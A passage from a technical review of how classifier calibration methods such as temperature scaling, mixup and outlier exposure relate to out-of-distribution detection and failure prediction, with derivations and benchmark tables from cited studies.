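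*Igeood* (2022) repeats the common explanation that the MSP is weak at OOD detection because miscalibration makes networks' softmax outputs "spiky". With two classes, a single temperature can make the outputs less spiky, but it can't improve how the MSP ranks inputs.

On source data, calibration ties a fixed confidence cut-off to a minimum accuracy. If a classifier is top-label calibrated, its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 are right at least 90% of the time. This helps people decide which predictions on familiar inputs to trust, but it doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above the cut-off. To reject only 5% of familiar inputs, one can set the cut-off from held-out source scores, as FPR95 does, whether or not the classifier is calibrated.

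AUROC also does not measure classification accuracy, which a deployed system needs. A detector can have a high AUROC while the classifier mislabels many of the inputs the detector accepts. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) discourages using AUROC for open-set recognition, in which a system must reject unknown classes and label known ones correctly.

The two-class result applies to scaling by a single temperature, and other corrections can change how inputs rank by confidence. BCTS, for example, also adds a constant to each class's logit. Suppose one input has a logit for class 1 that is 2 higher than its logit for class 2, and another has a logit for class 2 that is 2.5 higher than its logit for class 1. Adding 1 to the class 1 logits changes these gaps to 3 and 1.5, which reverses their order. Whether this helps detection depends on which input is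 unfamiliar.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a network that learns a different temperature for each input. These temperatures can also reorder inputs, even with two classes, because a large gap divided by a high temperature can be smaller than a modest gap divided by a low one.

Rounding creates another exception. In single-precision arithmetic, a two-class network gives a probability of exactly 1 for any logit gap above about 17, so inputs with gaps of 18 and 30 tie. At temperature 10, their MSPs are 0.86 and 0.95, which restores the correct order. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, looked for this effect in networks with more classes. They found no effect in networks trained from scratch, but in pre-trained networks it lowered AUROC by an average of 0.3 percentage points.

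### Three or more classes: the ranking can change

With three classes, the MSP depends on the two gaps between the top logit and the others, and temperature changes how much each gap matters. Suppose input A's top logit exceeds the other two by 2 and 10, and input B's exceeds both of the others by 3.

| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Raising the temperature above about 1.45 reverses the order of A and B. This corrects the ranking if A is familiar and B is not, and makes it wrong in the opposite case.

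We can see why by writing $d_k$ for the top logit's lead over logit $k$. Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSP}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-d_k/T}$$

At very low temperatures, the term for the second-highest logit is much larger than the terms for lower logits, so the MSP ranks inputs by the gap between the top two logits, which is 2 for A and 3 for B.

At high temperatures, every exponent is small, and we can expand the exponentials:

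$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSP}} \approx K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_k d_k + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_k d_k^2$$

As $T$ grows, the last term shrinks faster than the one before it, so the ranking eventually depends only on $\sum_k d_k$. This sum is $K$ times the difference between the top logit and the mean logit. The difference is 4 for A and 2 for B, so A now ranks higher.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) interpret this difference another way in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*. At temperature 1, the difference exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's output from the uniform distribution by at most $\log K$. A large difference therefore means the prediction is far from uniform.

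### Why ODIN uses such high temperatures

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with a slight shift of each pixel in the direction that increases the MSP. The scores of familiar images tend to rise more, which separates them further from unfamiliar ones.

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and chose the one with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 held-out OOD images. The chosen temperature was nearly always 1,000, though temperatures above about 100 made little further difference.

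Their explanation resembles the example of A and B. For an image of a dog, a CIFAR-10 network's "cat" logit is close to its "dog" logit, but its "truck" logit is much lower. An unfamiliar image may also produce one large logit, but the others tend to be close together. At temperature 1, the high "cat" logit lowers the dog image's MSP. At a high temperature, the very low logits for classes such as "truck" also affect the MSP, and the dog image's MSP rises relative to that of the unfamiliar image.

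A temperature of 1,000 would be useless for calibration. With ten classes, if the top logit leads each of the others by 10, the MSP at that temperature is 0.101. Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were right more than 95% of the time, so confidences this low would give an ECE of about 0.85, and a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would reject every image.

The temperature that calibrates a network minimises NLL on labelled source data, while ODIN's temperature minimises the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equal. The best temperature for detection also depends on the OOD data. Liang and colleagues' search selected a temperature of 1 when the OOD images came from 20 CIFAR-100 classes left out of training.

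### Source calibration does not extend to unfamiliar inputs

Calibration compares predictions with outcomes on the source distribution, so an input that never occurs there does not affect any measure of source calibration, whatever the classifier predicts for it.

Suppose two classifiers sort photographs into cats and dogs. On source photographs, they give identical outputs, always with a confidence of 0.8, and they are right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated there. No amount of source data could distinguish them. When shown trucks, the first gives each class a probability of 0.5, while the second gives "dog" a probability of 1. Using low confidence to detect trucks therefore gives an AUROC of 1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second.

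Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting new classes. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 on standard small-image benchmarks. Among ImageNet models of different types, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for more distinct ones. They use calibration to explain this, arguing that models with lower test error should be better calibrated, so their low-confidence predictions should be a better sign of a new class.

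The correlation is useful for choosing a model, but calibration doesn't explain it well. Calibration requires a classifier to have low confidence on familiar inputs that it often gets wrong, but not on new classes. More accurate models are also not always better calibrated, as the comparison of ConvNeXt with an older vision transformer showed. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found may instead come from better features, since a network that has learned more about its classes may also respond more distinctively to images from outside them.

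### Familiar inputs that are hard to classify

A calibrated classifier can also be unsure about inputs that come from the source. If a photograph from the source could equally well show a cat or a dog, the right probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Its MSP is then 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, so any cut-off that accepts the photograph also accepts every OOD input.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this a confusion between label uncertainty (doubt about which known class is correct) and OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the input comes from the source distribution).

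Li and colleagues tested the difference on ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label, such as pictures of several objects. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less confident in their predictions for these photographs than for others in ImageNet. Scores based on logits distinguished these photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

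With a fixed cut-off, better calibration can make a detector reject more familiar inputs. If an overconfident network gives an ambiguous photograph of a familiar kind a confidence of 0.95, the photograph passes a cut-off of 0.9. If calibration lowers that confidence to a correct value of 0.6, the detector rejects the photograph.

### The best detector uses a density ratio

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all inputs are OOD. Let $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$ be the density of input $x$ among these inputs, and $p_s(x)$ its density in the source. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ is OOD:

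$$P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\mathrm{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_s(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)/p_s(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if a detector thresholds this ratio, no other detector that accepts the same share of familiar inputs accepts fewer OOD inputs.

Class probabilities do not determine the ratio. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the source. One photograph has a density of 0.04 among cats and 0.01 among dogs, and a second has densities of 0.0004 and 0.0001. The correct probability of "cat" is 0.8 for both, but the second photograph's density in the source is 100 times lower.

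If both photographs have a density of 0.01 among OOD inputs, and half of all inputs are OOD, the first has a 29% chance of being OOD and the second a 98% chance. Their MSPs are identical, so even a classifier that outputs the true $p(y \mid x)$ for every input could not distinguish them by confidence.

The energy score is meant to recover the missing density. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the negative energy of source inputs, which aligns the score with $p_s(x)$. But training by NLL does not guarantee this alignment, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities. If that number differs between inputs, the energy ranking can change in any way without affecting the training loss. Any link between energy and density must therefore come from how networks learn in practice.

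Even knowing $p_s(x)$ exactly would not be enough to determine the best OOD detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which source inputs and OOD inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by source density treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. The AUROC is about 0.86 when ranking by source density and 0.92 when ranking by the ratio of OOD density to source density. The best detector therefore depends on which OOD inputs one expects, and source data cannot provide that information.

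### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move far enough from the data. A ReLU network replaces negative internal values with zero. This divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input, plus a constant.

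To follow the proof, take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The resulting points lie on a straight line leading away from the origin. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in one of them for good. In that region,

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The logit with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ eventually overtakes the others, and its lead over each of them then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The MSP therefore approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region, and it then holds for almost every direction.

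Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by $T$. If the lead in a two-class network grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, the MSP reaches 0.9 at about $\alpha = 4.4$ when $T = 1$ and about $\alpha = 4{,}400$ when $T = 1{,}000$. Adding a constant for each class doesn't help either, because the lead eventually exceeds any constant. The top logit's lead over the mean also grows, so the high-temperature ranking fails in the same way.

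The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on distance from the training examples, behaves in the opposite way. Far from the data, all its logits approach zero, so its probabilities approach a uniform distribution.

Image pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but networks can still make confident predictions on meaningless images within that range. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until ReLU networks were 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, each of the four networks they had trained in the usual way still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

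Many tabular inputs have no natural limit. For example, a laboratory result entered in the wrong unit may be 1,000 times too large. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, describe a related theorem by Ulmer and Cinà, which shows that under certain conditions, increasing a single variable is enough to push a ReLU network's confidence towards 1.

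Azizmalayeri and colleagues address this by adding a penalty when values in the layer before the logits are larger than almost any seen on source data. On five tabular datasets with artificially enlarged variables, the penalty improved the AUROC of the MSP by 45.6% on average. Unlike temperature scaling, it treats an input with extreme internal values differently from a familiar input with the same confidence.

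### Why confidence often works anyway

Pearce and colleagues best explain why confidence detects many OOD images despite these objections. They report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for softmax confidence across standard image benchmarks, while methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

Their explanation starts with the last layer of the network, which computes each logit from a vector of features $h$ and a vector of weights $w_k$ for the class. If the constant for each class is small, as they found in trained networks, then

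$$z_k \approx \|w_k\|\,\|h\| \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Training teaches the network to detect features that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, so $\|h\|$ is smaller and all the logits shrink. This has the same effect as a higher temperature, but applied to that image alone. It can therefore separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which a single temperature for all inputs cannot do with two classes.

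Unfamiliar images also tend to combine features in unusual ways, so $h$ does not point clearly towards any class. Because the weight vectors in trained networks spread out fairly evenly, a feature vector that matches no class well tends to produce low confidence.

Pearce and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network on 9×9-pixel black-and-white images of digits. They ran about 100 million random images through it and kept the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These images were noisy but contained shapes that resembled digits, so the network's high confidence was at least partly a response to the features it had learned.

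They also argue that two-dimensional diagrams, which often show networks becoming confident far from the data, are misleading. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to multiply an input by a large number, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, but most unfamiliar photographs are not familiar ones with their pixel values scaled up.

Pearce and colleagues then measured how much different causes contribute to the errors of confidence-based detection. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884. Replacing it with an estimate of how common each feature vector was in the training data raised this to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 to correcting softmax's high confidence far from the training features and its low confidence on ambiguous inputs. They attribute the remaining gap of 0.074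 to a perfect score to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images.

No temperature can fix complete overlap, because images with identical features also have identical logits. The division between the two causes is approximate, since it assumes Pearce and colleagues' density estimate is accurate. The choice of images also favored confidence scores, because the OOD images came from unrelated datasets and the familiar images were rarely ambiguous. Pearce and colleagues say their results do not address calibration.

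### The case against classifier-based detection

Li and colleagues reject OOD detection with classifiers trained only on known classes. A network that separates cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane shares a feature that the network uses to recognise dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog.

Overlap is common when the unfamiliar class resembles a known one. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A detector based on the distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

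Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 of scores based on logits was above 60%. The features of familiar and OOD images overlapped less in larger models, but the improvement was slow. Li and colleagues estimated the remaining overlap by training a linear classifier on examples of both to separate their features. Even with features from the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest dataset was below 0.95. They call this shortfall from a perfect score irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might have separated the features better.

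Their tests on text show that a detector's purpose also matters. A language model trained on one dataset of sentence pairs, labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, accepted more than 95% of pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, at the usual threshold. SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the confident answers may have been correct. Accepting these pairs is a failure only if the detector is meant to catch any change in the data, not just new classes.

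Li and colleagues acknowledge that the MSP still performs about as well as more complicated methods. They show that confidence cannot be reliable for every kind of OOD input, which is compatible with Pearce and colleagues' finding that it works well on many unrelated images. In practice, though, a user may not know which kind of input will appear.

One response is to train the classifier with an additional class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

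## Experiments on calibration and OOD detection

Temperature scaling often removes most of a classifier's calibration error but barely changes how well its confidence can be used to detect OOD inputs. Some training methods improve detection much more, but they usually also change the features a network learns or train it on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so better calibration may not be the cause.

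### Temperature scaling on image benchmarks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared nearly 40 detection methods under the same conditions. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They tested each network on "near" OOD images, which are hard to distinguish from images like the training data, and on "far" OOD images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and the far images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's OOD datasets have no obvious division by subject because its classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how hard they were to detect.

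The table gives the AUROC of the MSP before and after temperature scaling.

| Training data | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.787 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.908 |
| ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.852 | 0.876 |

Temperature scaling raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.008 on average. The largest gain was on far images for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs, but on ImageNet-200 they were several times larger. The gain was smallest with ten classes and largest with 1,000, which makes sense because a single temperature can reorder inputs only when there are three or more classes.

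Changing the score had larger effects, some of them harmful. ASH removes most of an input's internal activations and adjusts the rest before computing a score. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 on far images for ImageNet but only 0.785 on far images for CIFAR-10, well below the plain MSP. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples worked well on near images for CIFAR-10 (0.906) but badly on those for ImageNet (0.711). Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Temperature scaling gave a small improvement and did no harm in these tests.

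The benchmark also included ODIN, which tunes its temperature for detection instead of calibration and shifts the pixels. ODIN did worse than the plain MSP on near images for all four training sets. On far images, it beat temperature scaling for every training set except CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.876 for temperature scaling. These results are weaker than those in the original ODIN paper, partly because the benchmark is harder. Zhang and colleagues left out two OOD datasets that Liang and colleagues had used, because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

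### Calibration error and AUROC side by side

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC before and after temperature scaling. They trained residual networks (a common design whose layers add corrections to their inputs) and tested them on three kinds of OOD image. "Scaled" images have one input value multiplied by ten. "Attacked" images contain small changes chosen to make the network confidently wrong. "Other" images come from different datasets. Each cell below gives the value before and after temperature scaling.

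| Training data | ECE | AUROC, scaled | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38% → 0.31% | 0.525 → 0.534 | 0.597 → 0.060 | 0.983 → 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.47% → 1.28% | 0.880 → 0.931 | 0.002 → 0.000 | 0.884 → 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.33% → 4.39% | 0.290 → 0.341 | 0.020 → 0.017 | 0.750 → 0.755 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE by about 70%, while the AUROC for detecting images from other datasets changed by 0.005 or less. On MNIST, calibration barely changed, but the AUROC fell by 0.035 on other datasets and collapsed on attacked images. How much ECE improves therefore doesn't predict how much detection changes, or even whether it gets better or worse.

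Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that temperature scaling improved AUROC by at most 1% across all their experiments. This fairly summarizes their results on tabular data, but the table contains larger changes in both directions. The rounding effect described earlier might explain the collapse on MNIST. Many clean and attacked digits may have tied at a confidence of exactly 1 until a higher temperature broke the ties and showed that the attacked digits had larger gaps between logits.

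Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tabular results match the theory for two classes exactly. One residual network predicted whether intensive-care patients in the eICU database would die in hospital, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 1.81% to 1.17%. To create OOD patients, the researchers multiplied one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. The AUROC was 0.479, 0.306 and 0.132, respectively, both before and after scaling.

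With an AUROC of 0.132, the detector usually ranks a patient with an impossible measurement as more familiar than a real one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues designed a penalty for extreme internal values that raised the AUROC to 0.936. The network was already well calibrated on real patients, and improving that calibration further could not correct its confidence on patients with impossible measurements.

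### Giving each image its own temperature

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested calibration methods that change the temperature from one input to another. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. They trained networks on Cityscapes, which contains daytime street scenes from European cities, mostly in good weather. They then tested them on IDD, from India, and on ACDC, which contains scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Calibration deteriorated sharply. For example, one ConvNeXt network had an ECE of 0.8% on Cityscapes, 5.3% on IDD and 20.1% on ACDC.

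They compared three ways of recalibrating the networks using only Cityscapes images:

- Ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for every image.
- Clustering sorts the calibration images into 16 groups by their features and fits a temperature for each group. A new image receives the temperature of the closest group.
- Local temperature scaling trains a small network to predict a temperature for each pixel.

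Ordinary temperature scaling worked best on Cityscapes but helped little on the other datasets. Local temperature scaling was best under strong shifts. On ACDC, it calibrated some models better than a single temperature fitted on ACDC images did.

For OOD detection, de Jorge and colleagues used each image's average pixel confidence to separate Cityscapes images from the shifted ones. Both clustering and local temperature scaling improved the AUROC, although clustering had barely improved calibration on the shifted images. Clustering tended to assign higher temperatures to shifted images than to Cityscapes images. These temperatures were not accurate enough to calibrate the predictions, but they lowered the confidence on shifted images relative to Cityscapes images, and AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence.

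For instance, suppose two images both have a gap of 3 between two logits at every pixel. If they share one temperature, their confidences are equal and the detector can't rank them. If the familiar image gets a temperature of 1.2 and the unfamiliar one a temperature of 2, their confidences are 0.92 and 0.82, and the detector ranks them correctly because the temperatures carry information about which image is unusual.

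de Jorge and colleagues also prove that reducing calibration error separately in two groups can increase it overall. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally large groups of inputs and is right 90% of the time on the first and 70% on the second. The errors cancel, so the overall ECE is zero. Now suppose separate temperatures change the confidence to 0.95 on the first group and 0.75 on the second. The error within each group has halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, but the classifier is now overconfident on both and the overall ECE has risen to 0.05. If the first group is familiar and the second is not, the AUROC for telling them apart has risen from 0.5 to 1. Overall calibration became worse while detection became perfect.

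De Jorge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" differently from most image benchmarks. They count a foggy street as OOD even though it contains the same classes as a clear one. Zhang and colleagues include tests of "full-spectrum" detection, in which the detector should accept corrupted or restyled images of known classes and reject only new classes. A calibrator that lowers confidence on foggy images would help with detecting OOD images in de Jorge and colleagues' sense but could hurt full-spectrum detection.

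### Training methods that reduce overconfidence

LogitNorm is intended to reduce overconfidence. It keeps the length of the logit vector constant during training, so the network can't lower its loss simply by making all its logits larger. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.923 on near-OOD images and from 0.907 to 0.967 on far-OOD images. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC on far-OOD images from 0.852 to 0.915 but lowered it on near-OOD images from 0.760 to 0.746.

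The comparison with temperature scaling suggests that calibration does not explain LogitNorm's gains. Temperature scaling also targets overconfidence, but on far images for CIFAR-10 it gained only 0.002, while LogitNorm gained 25 times as much. The main difference is that LogitNorm retrains the whole network, so it can change the features as well as the scale of the logits.

LogitNorm doesn't remove overconfidence everywhere, either. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used it to train a network to recognise signs of diabetic eye disease from tabular data. When they multiplied a variable by 1,000, the AUROC of the MSP was 0.317, which is worse than guessing.

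Mixup is another common method for improving calibration. It trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the network learns to be less certain about images that fall between classes. RegMixup, a later version, trains on ordinary images as well as blends. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC of the MSP from 0.760 to 0.770 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.863 on far-OOD images.

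RegMixup also raised classification accuracy from 76.2% to 76.7%, so the network had probably learned better features. Its effect on OOD detection depended on the score. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, RegMixup improved the MSP's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.841 but reduced ASH's from 0.824 to 0.794. This suggests that better calibration does not generally improve a network's ability to recognise unfamiliar images.

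*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) introduces RefCal, which combines a calibration method with a loss meant to improve refinement, the separation of inputs from different classes. RefCal raised AUROC and lowered FPR95 in detecting unfamiliar classes. Since it changes both calibration and the learned features, the improvement cannot be attributed to calibration alone. The loss was also difficult to combine with some calibration methods, including mixup, on some datasets.

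### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images. Alongside ordinary training on labelled images, it trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for a collection of outliers. The table compares the AUROC of OE in the OpenOOD tests with that of the MSP after ordinary training.

| Training data | Near, ordinary | Near, OE | Far, ordinary | Far, OE |
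|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

OE improved detection by far more than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Part of the gain on near images may come from similarity between the training outliers and the test images. Zhang and colleagues made sure the two shared no classes, but the outliers for the CIFAR networks and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near datasets, both come from ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, OE made detection of far images slightly worse.

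Training on outliers does not guarantee better OOD detection. MCD, another method that trains on them, had a lower AUROC than the ordinary MSP on CIFAR-100, for both near and far OOD images. A third, UDG, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1% and also reduced the AUROC.

OE improves detection but worsens calibration on in-distribution data. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports that networks trained on outliers, including OE networks, were underconfident and therefore badly calibrated on in-distribution images before rescaling. Their probabilities suited the training data, which was an equal mixture of in-distribution images and outliers.

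Suppose a ten-class network cannot distinguish certain familiar images of dogs from certain outliers, and the two are equally common in training. If we give each outlier a random label, a tenth of the outliers are labeled "dog", as are all the familiar images. The share of this group labeled "dog" is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. A confidence of 0.55 is correct for the mixture but 45 percentage points too low for the familiar images alone.

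When the authors calculated ECE on such a mixture, with random labels for the outliers, the ranking reversed, and networks trained on outliers had far lower ECEs than networks trained only on familiar images. Calibration on a mixture that includes the right outliers is related to detection because it requires low confidence on those outliers. The usual ECE measures calibration only on the source, which is unrelated to detection, so it can make the better detector look like the less reliable classifier.

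Temperature scaling can restore an OE network's calibration on familiar images after training. The paper recommends doing this before comparing confidence values between networks trained in different ways. Otherwise, a prediction with a confidence of 0.7 might be nearly certain to be right if it comes from an OE network, but right only 60% of the time if it comes from an ordinary one.

A recent variant, *AOE* (2026), uses a learned temperature to adjust the labels of outliers during training. The idea was inspired by temperature scaling, but this temperature changes the training targets for outliers rather than the final predictions for familiar inputs. A gain from it would therefore be evidence for better outlier training, not for source calibration.

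### Adding a calibration penalty and outliers separately

In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) tested a calibration penalty and outlier training separately and together. The penalty is added to the training loss and grows with calibration error. The outlier method, called confidence minimisation, trains the network to be as uncertain as possible on an unlabelled dataset that contains OOD inputs.

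Huang trained ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which replace each weight with a probability distribution. Huang trained each type with neither addition, with each one alone and with both, giving eight versions. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from Tiny ImageNet.

The penalty improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but did not improve detection of Tiny ImageNet images, whereas confidence minimisation did. The versions with and without the penalty were otherwise alike, so comparing them gives stronger evidence than comparing unrelated methods. However, the comparison covers only one pair of datasets, and another calibration penalty might affect the features differently.

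Confidence minimisation also made the network perform worse on familiar images. Huang describes good source calibration and good OOD detection as conflicting goals, and adds a third step, selective calibration, to reconcile them. In this step, the system withholds predictions on inputs with a large expected gap between confidence and accuracy. The remaining predictions can then be well calibrated, but the system answers fewer inputs.

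### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Failure prediction uses confidence to separate a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. It differs from OOD detection because all the inputs belong to known classes, although studies of both report AUROC. In failure prediction, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

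Better calibration does not necessarily raise the AUROC, even though it makes confidence a better estimate of the chance of being right. A training method could remove all calibration error by giving every prediction a confidence equal to the classifier's accuracy. The AUROC would then fall to 0.5, as with the constant classifier described earlier.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that many popular calibration methods have this kind of effect. Besides mixup, they tested label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and shares the difference among the other classes. They also tested focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows the AUROCs for failure prediction on CIFAR-10 with four network designs.

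| Training | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.920 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.913 |

Ordinary training was best in every column. Label smoothing reduced performance the most, and focal loss reduced it very little. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC for ResNet-110 was 0.850 with ordinary training and 0.829 with label smoothing. Zhu and colleagues explain that these calibration methods bring average confidence closer to accuracy but make correct and incorrect predictions harder to separate. They also found that temperature scaling did not improve failure prediction.

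This conclusion depends on the measure. Mixup lowered the AUROC for all four networks on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered the FPR95, which for this task is the share of wrong predictions that pass a threshold accepting 95% of the correct ones. For ConvMixer, the FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 37.6%. A user who needs to keep 95% of the correct predictions would therefore prefer mixup, despite its lower AUROC.

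Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, reply that a suitable calibration method can help failure prediction in certain tasks. They object that most calibration methods were designed for overconfident networks. Nine of the 13 ImageNet networks they tested were underconfident by their measure, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence in each class.

The method gives each class its own temperature, which is higher for overconfident classes and lower for underconfident ones. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of a Swin transformer from 8.7% to 1.4%, while ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 2.1%. For an EfficientNet, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE only from 14.5% to 14.4%, but the class temperatures reduced it to 1.4%.

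Ao and colleagues report that the method also improved failure prediction. This contradicts the results of Zhu and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Dividing each class's logit by a different number is much like no-bias vector scaling, which can reorder predictions and even change the predicted class. Zhu and colleagues show that better calibration does not guarantee better separation, but a particular correction can still be useful, as Ao and colleagues show.

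*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) also found that models whose AUROC for failure prediction improved after temperature scaling did not necessarily improve in ECE, and vice versa. The models with higher AUROCs after scaling tended to be those scaled with a temperature below 1, which sharpens predictions. The authors conclude that whether to use temperature scaling depends on the task.

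OOD detection can also conflict with failure prediction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular OOD detection methods make it harder to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. They attribute this to lower confidence on familiar inputs that the network classifies correctly. A detector can still score those inputs above unfamiliar ones, even when their scores overlap with those of inputs the network misclassifies.

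This matters in practice because most inputs to a deployed system usually come from known classes, so many of its errors will be ordinary misclassifications. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that a system should reject both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. They propose training networks to reach "flat minima", weight settings where small changes barely increase the loss. Their method improved calibration, failure prediction and OOD detection. Like LogitNorm, it changes the whole network, so these results don't show that better calibration caused the other two improvements.

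### Comparing models and recalibrating one model

A correlation between calibration and detection across models would not show that recalibrating a particular model improves its detection. Models differ in architecture, training data and accuracy, and any of these could affect both calibration and detection.

In related research on calibration under distribution shift, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the architectures best calibrated on familiar data also tended to be the best calibrated on shifted data. But it cites earlier work showing that improvements from calibration methods on familiar data don't necessarily carry over to shifted data. Evidence for choosing a better-calibrated architecture is therefore not evidence for recalibrating an existing model, or vice versa.

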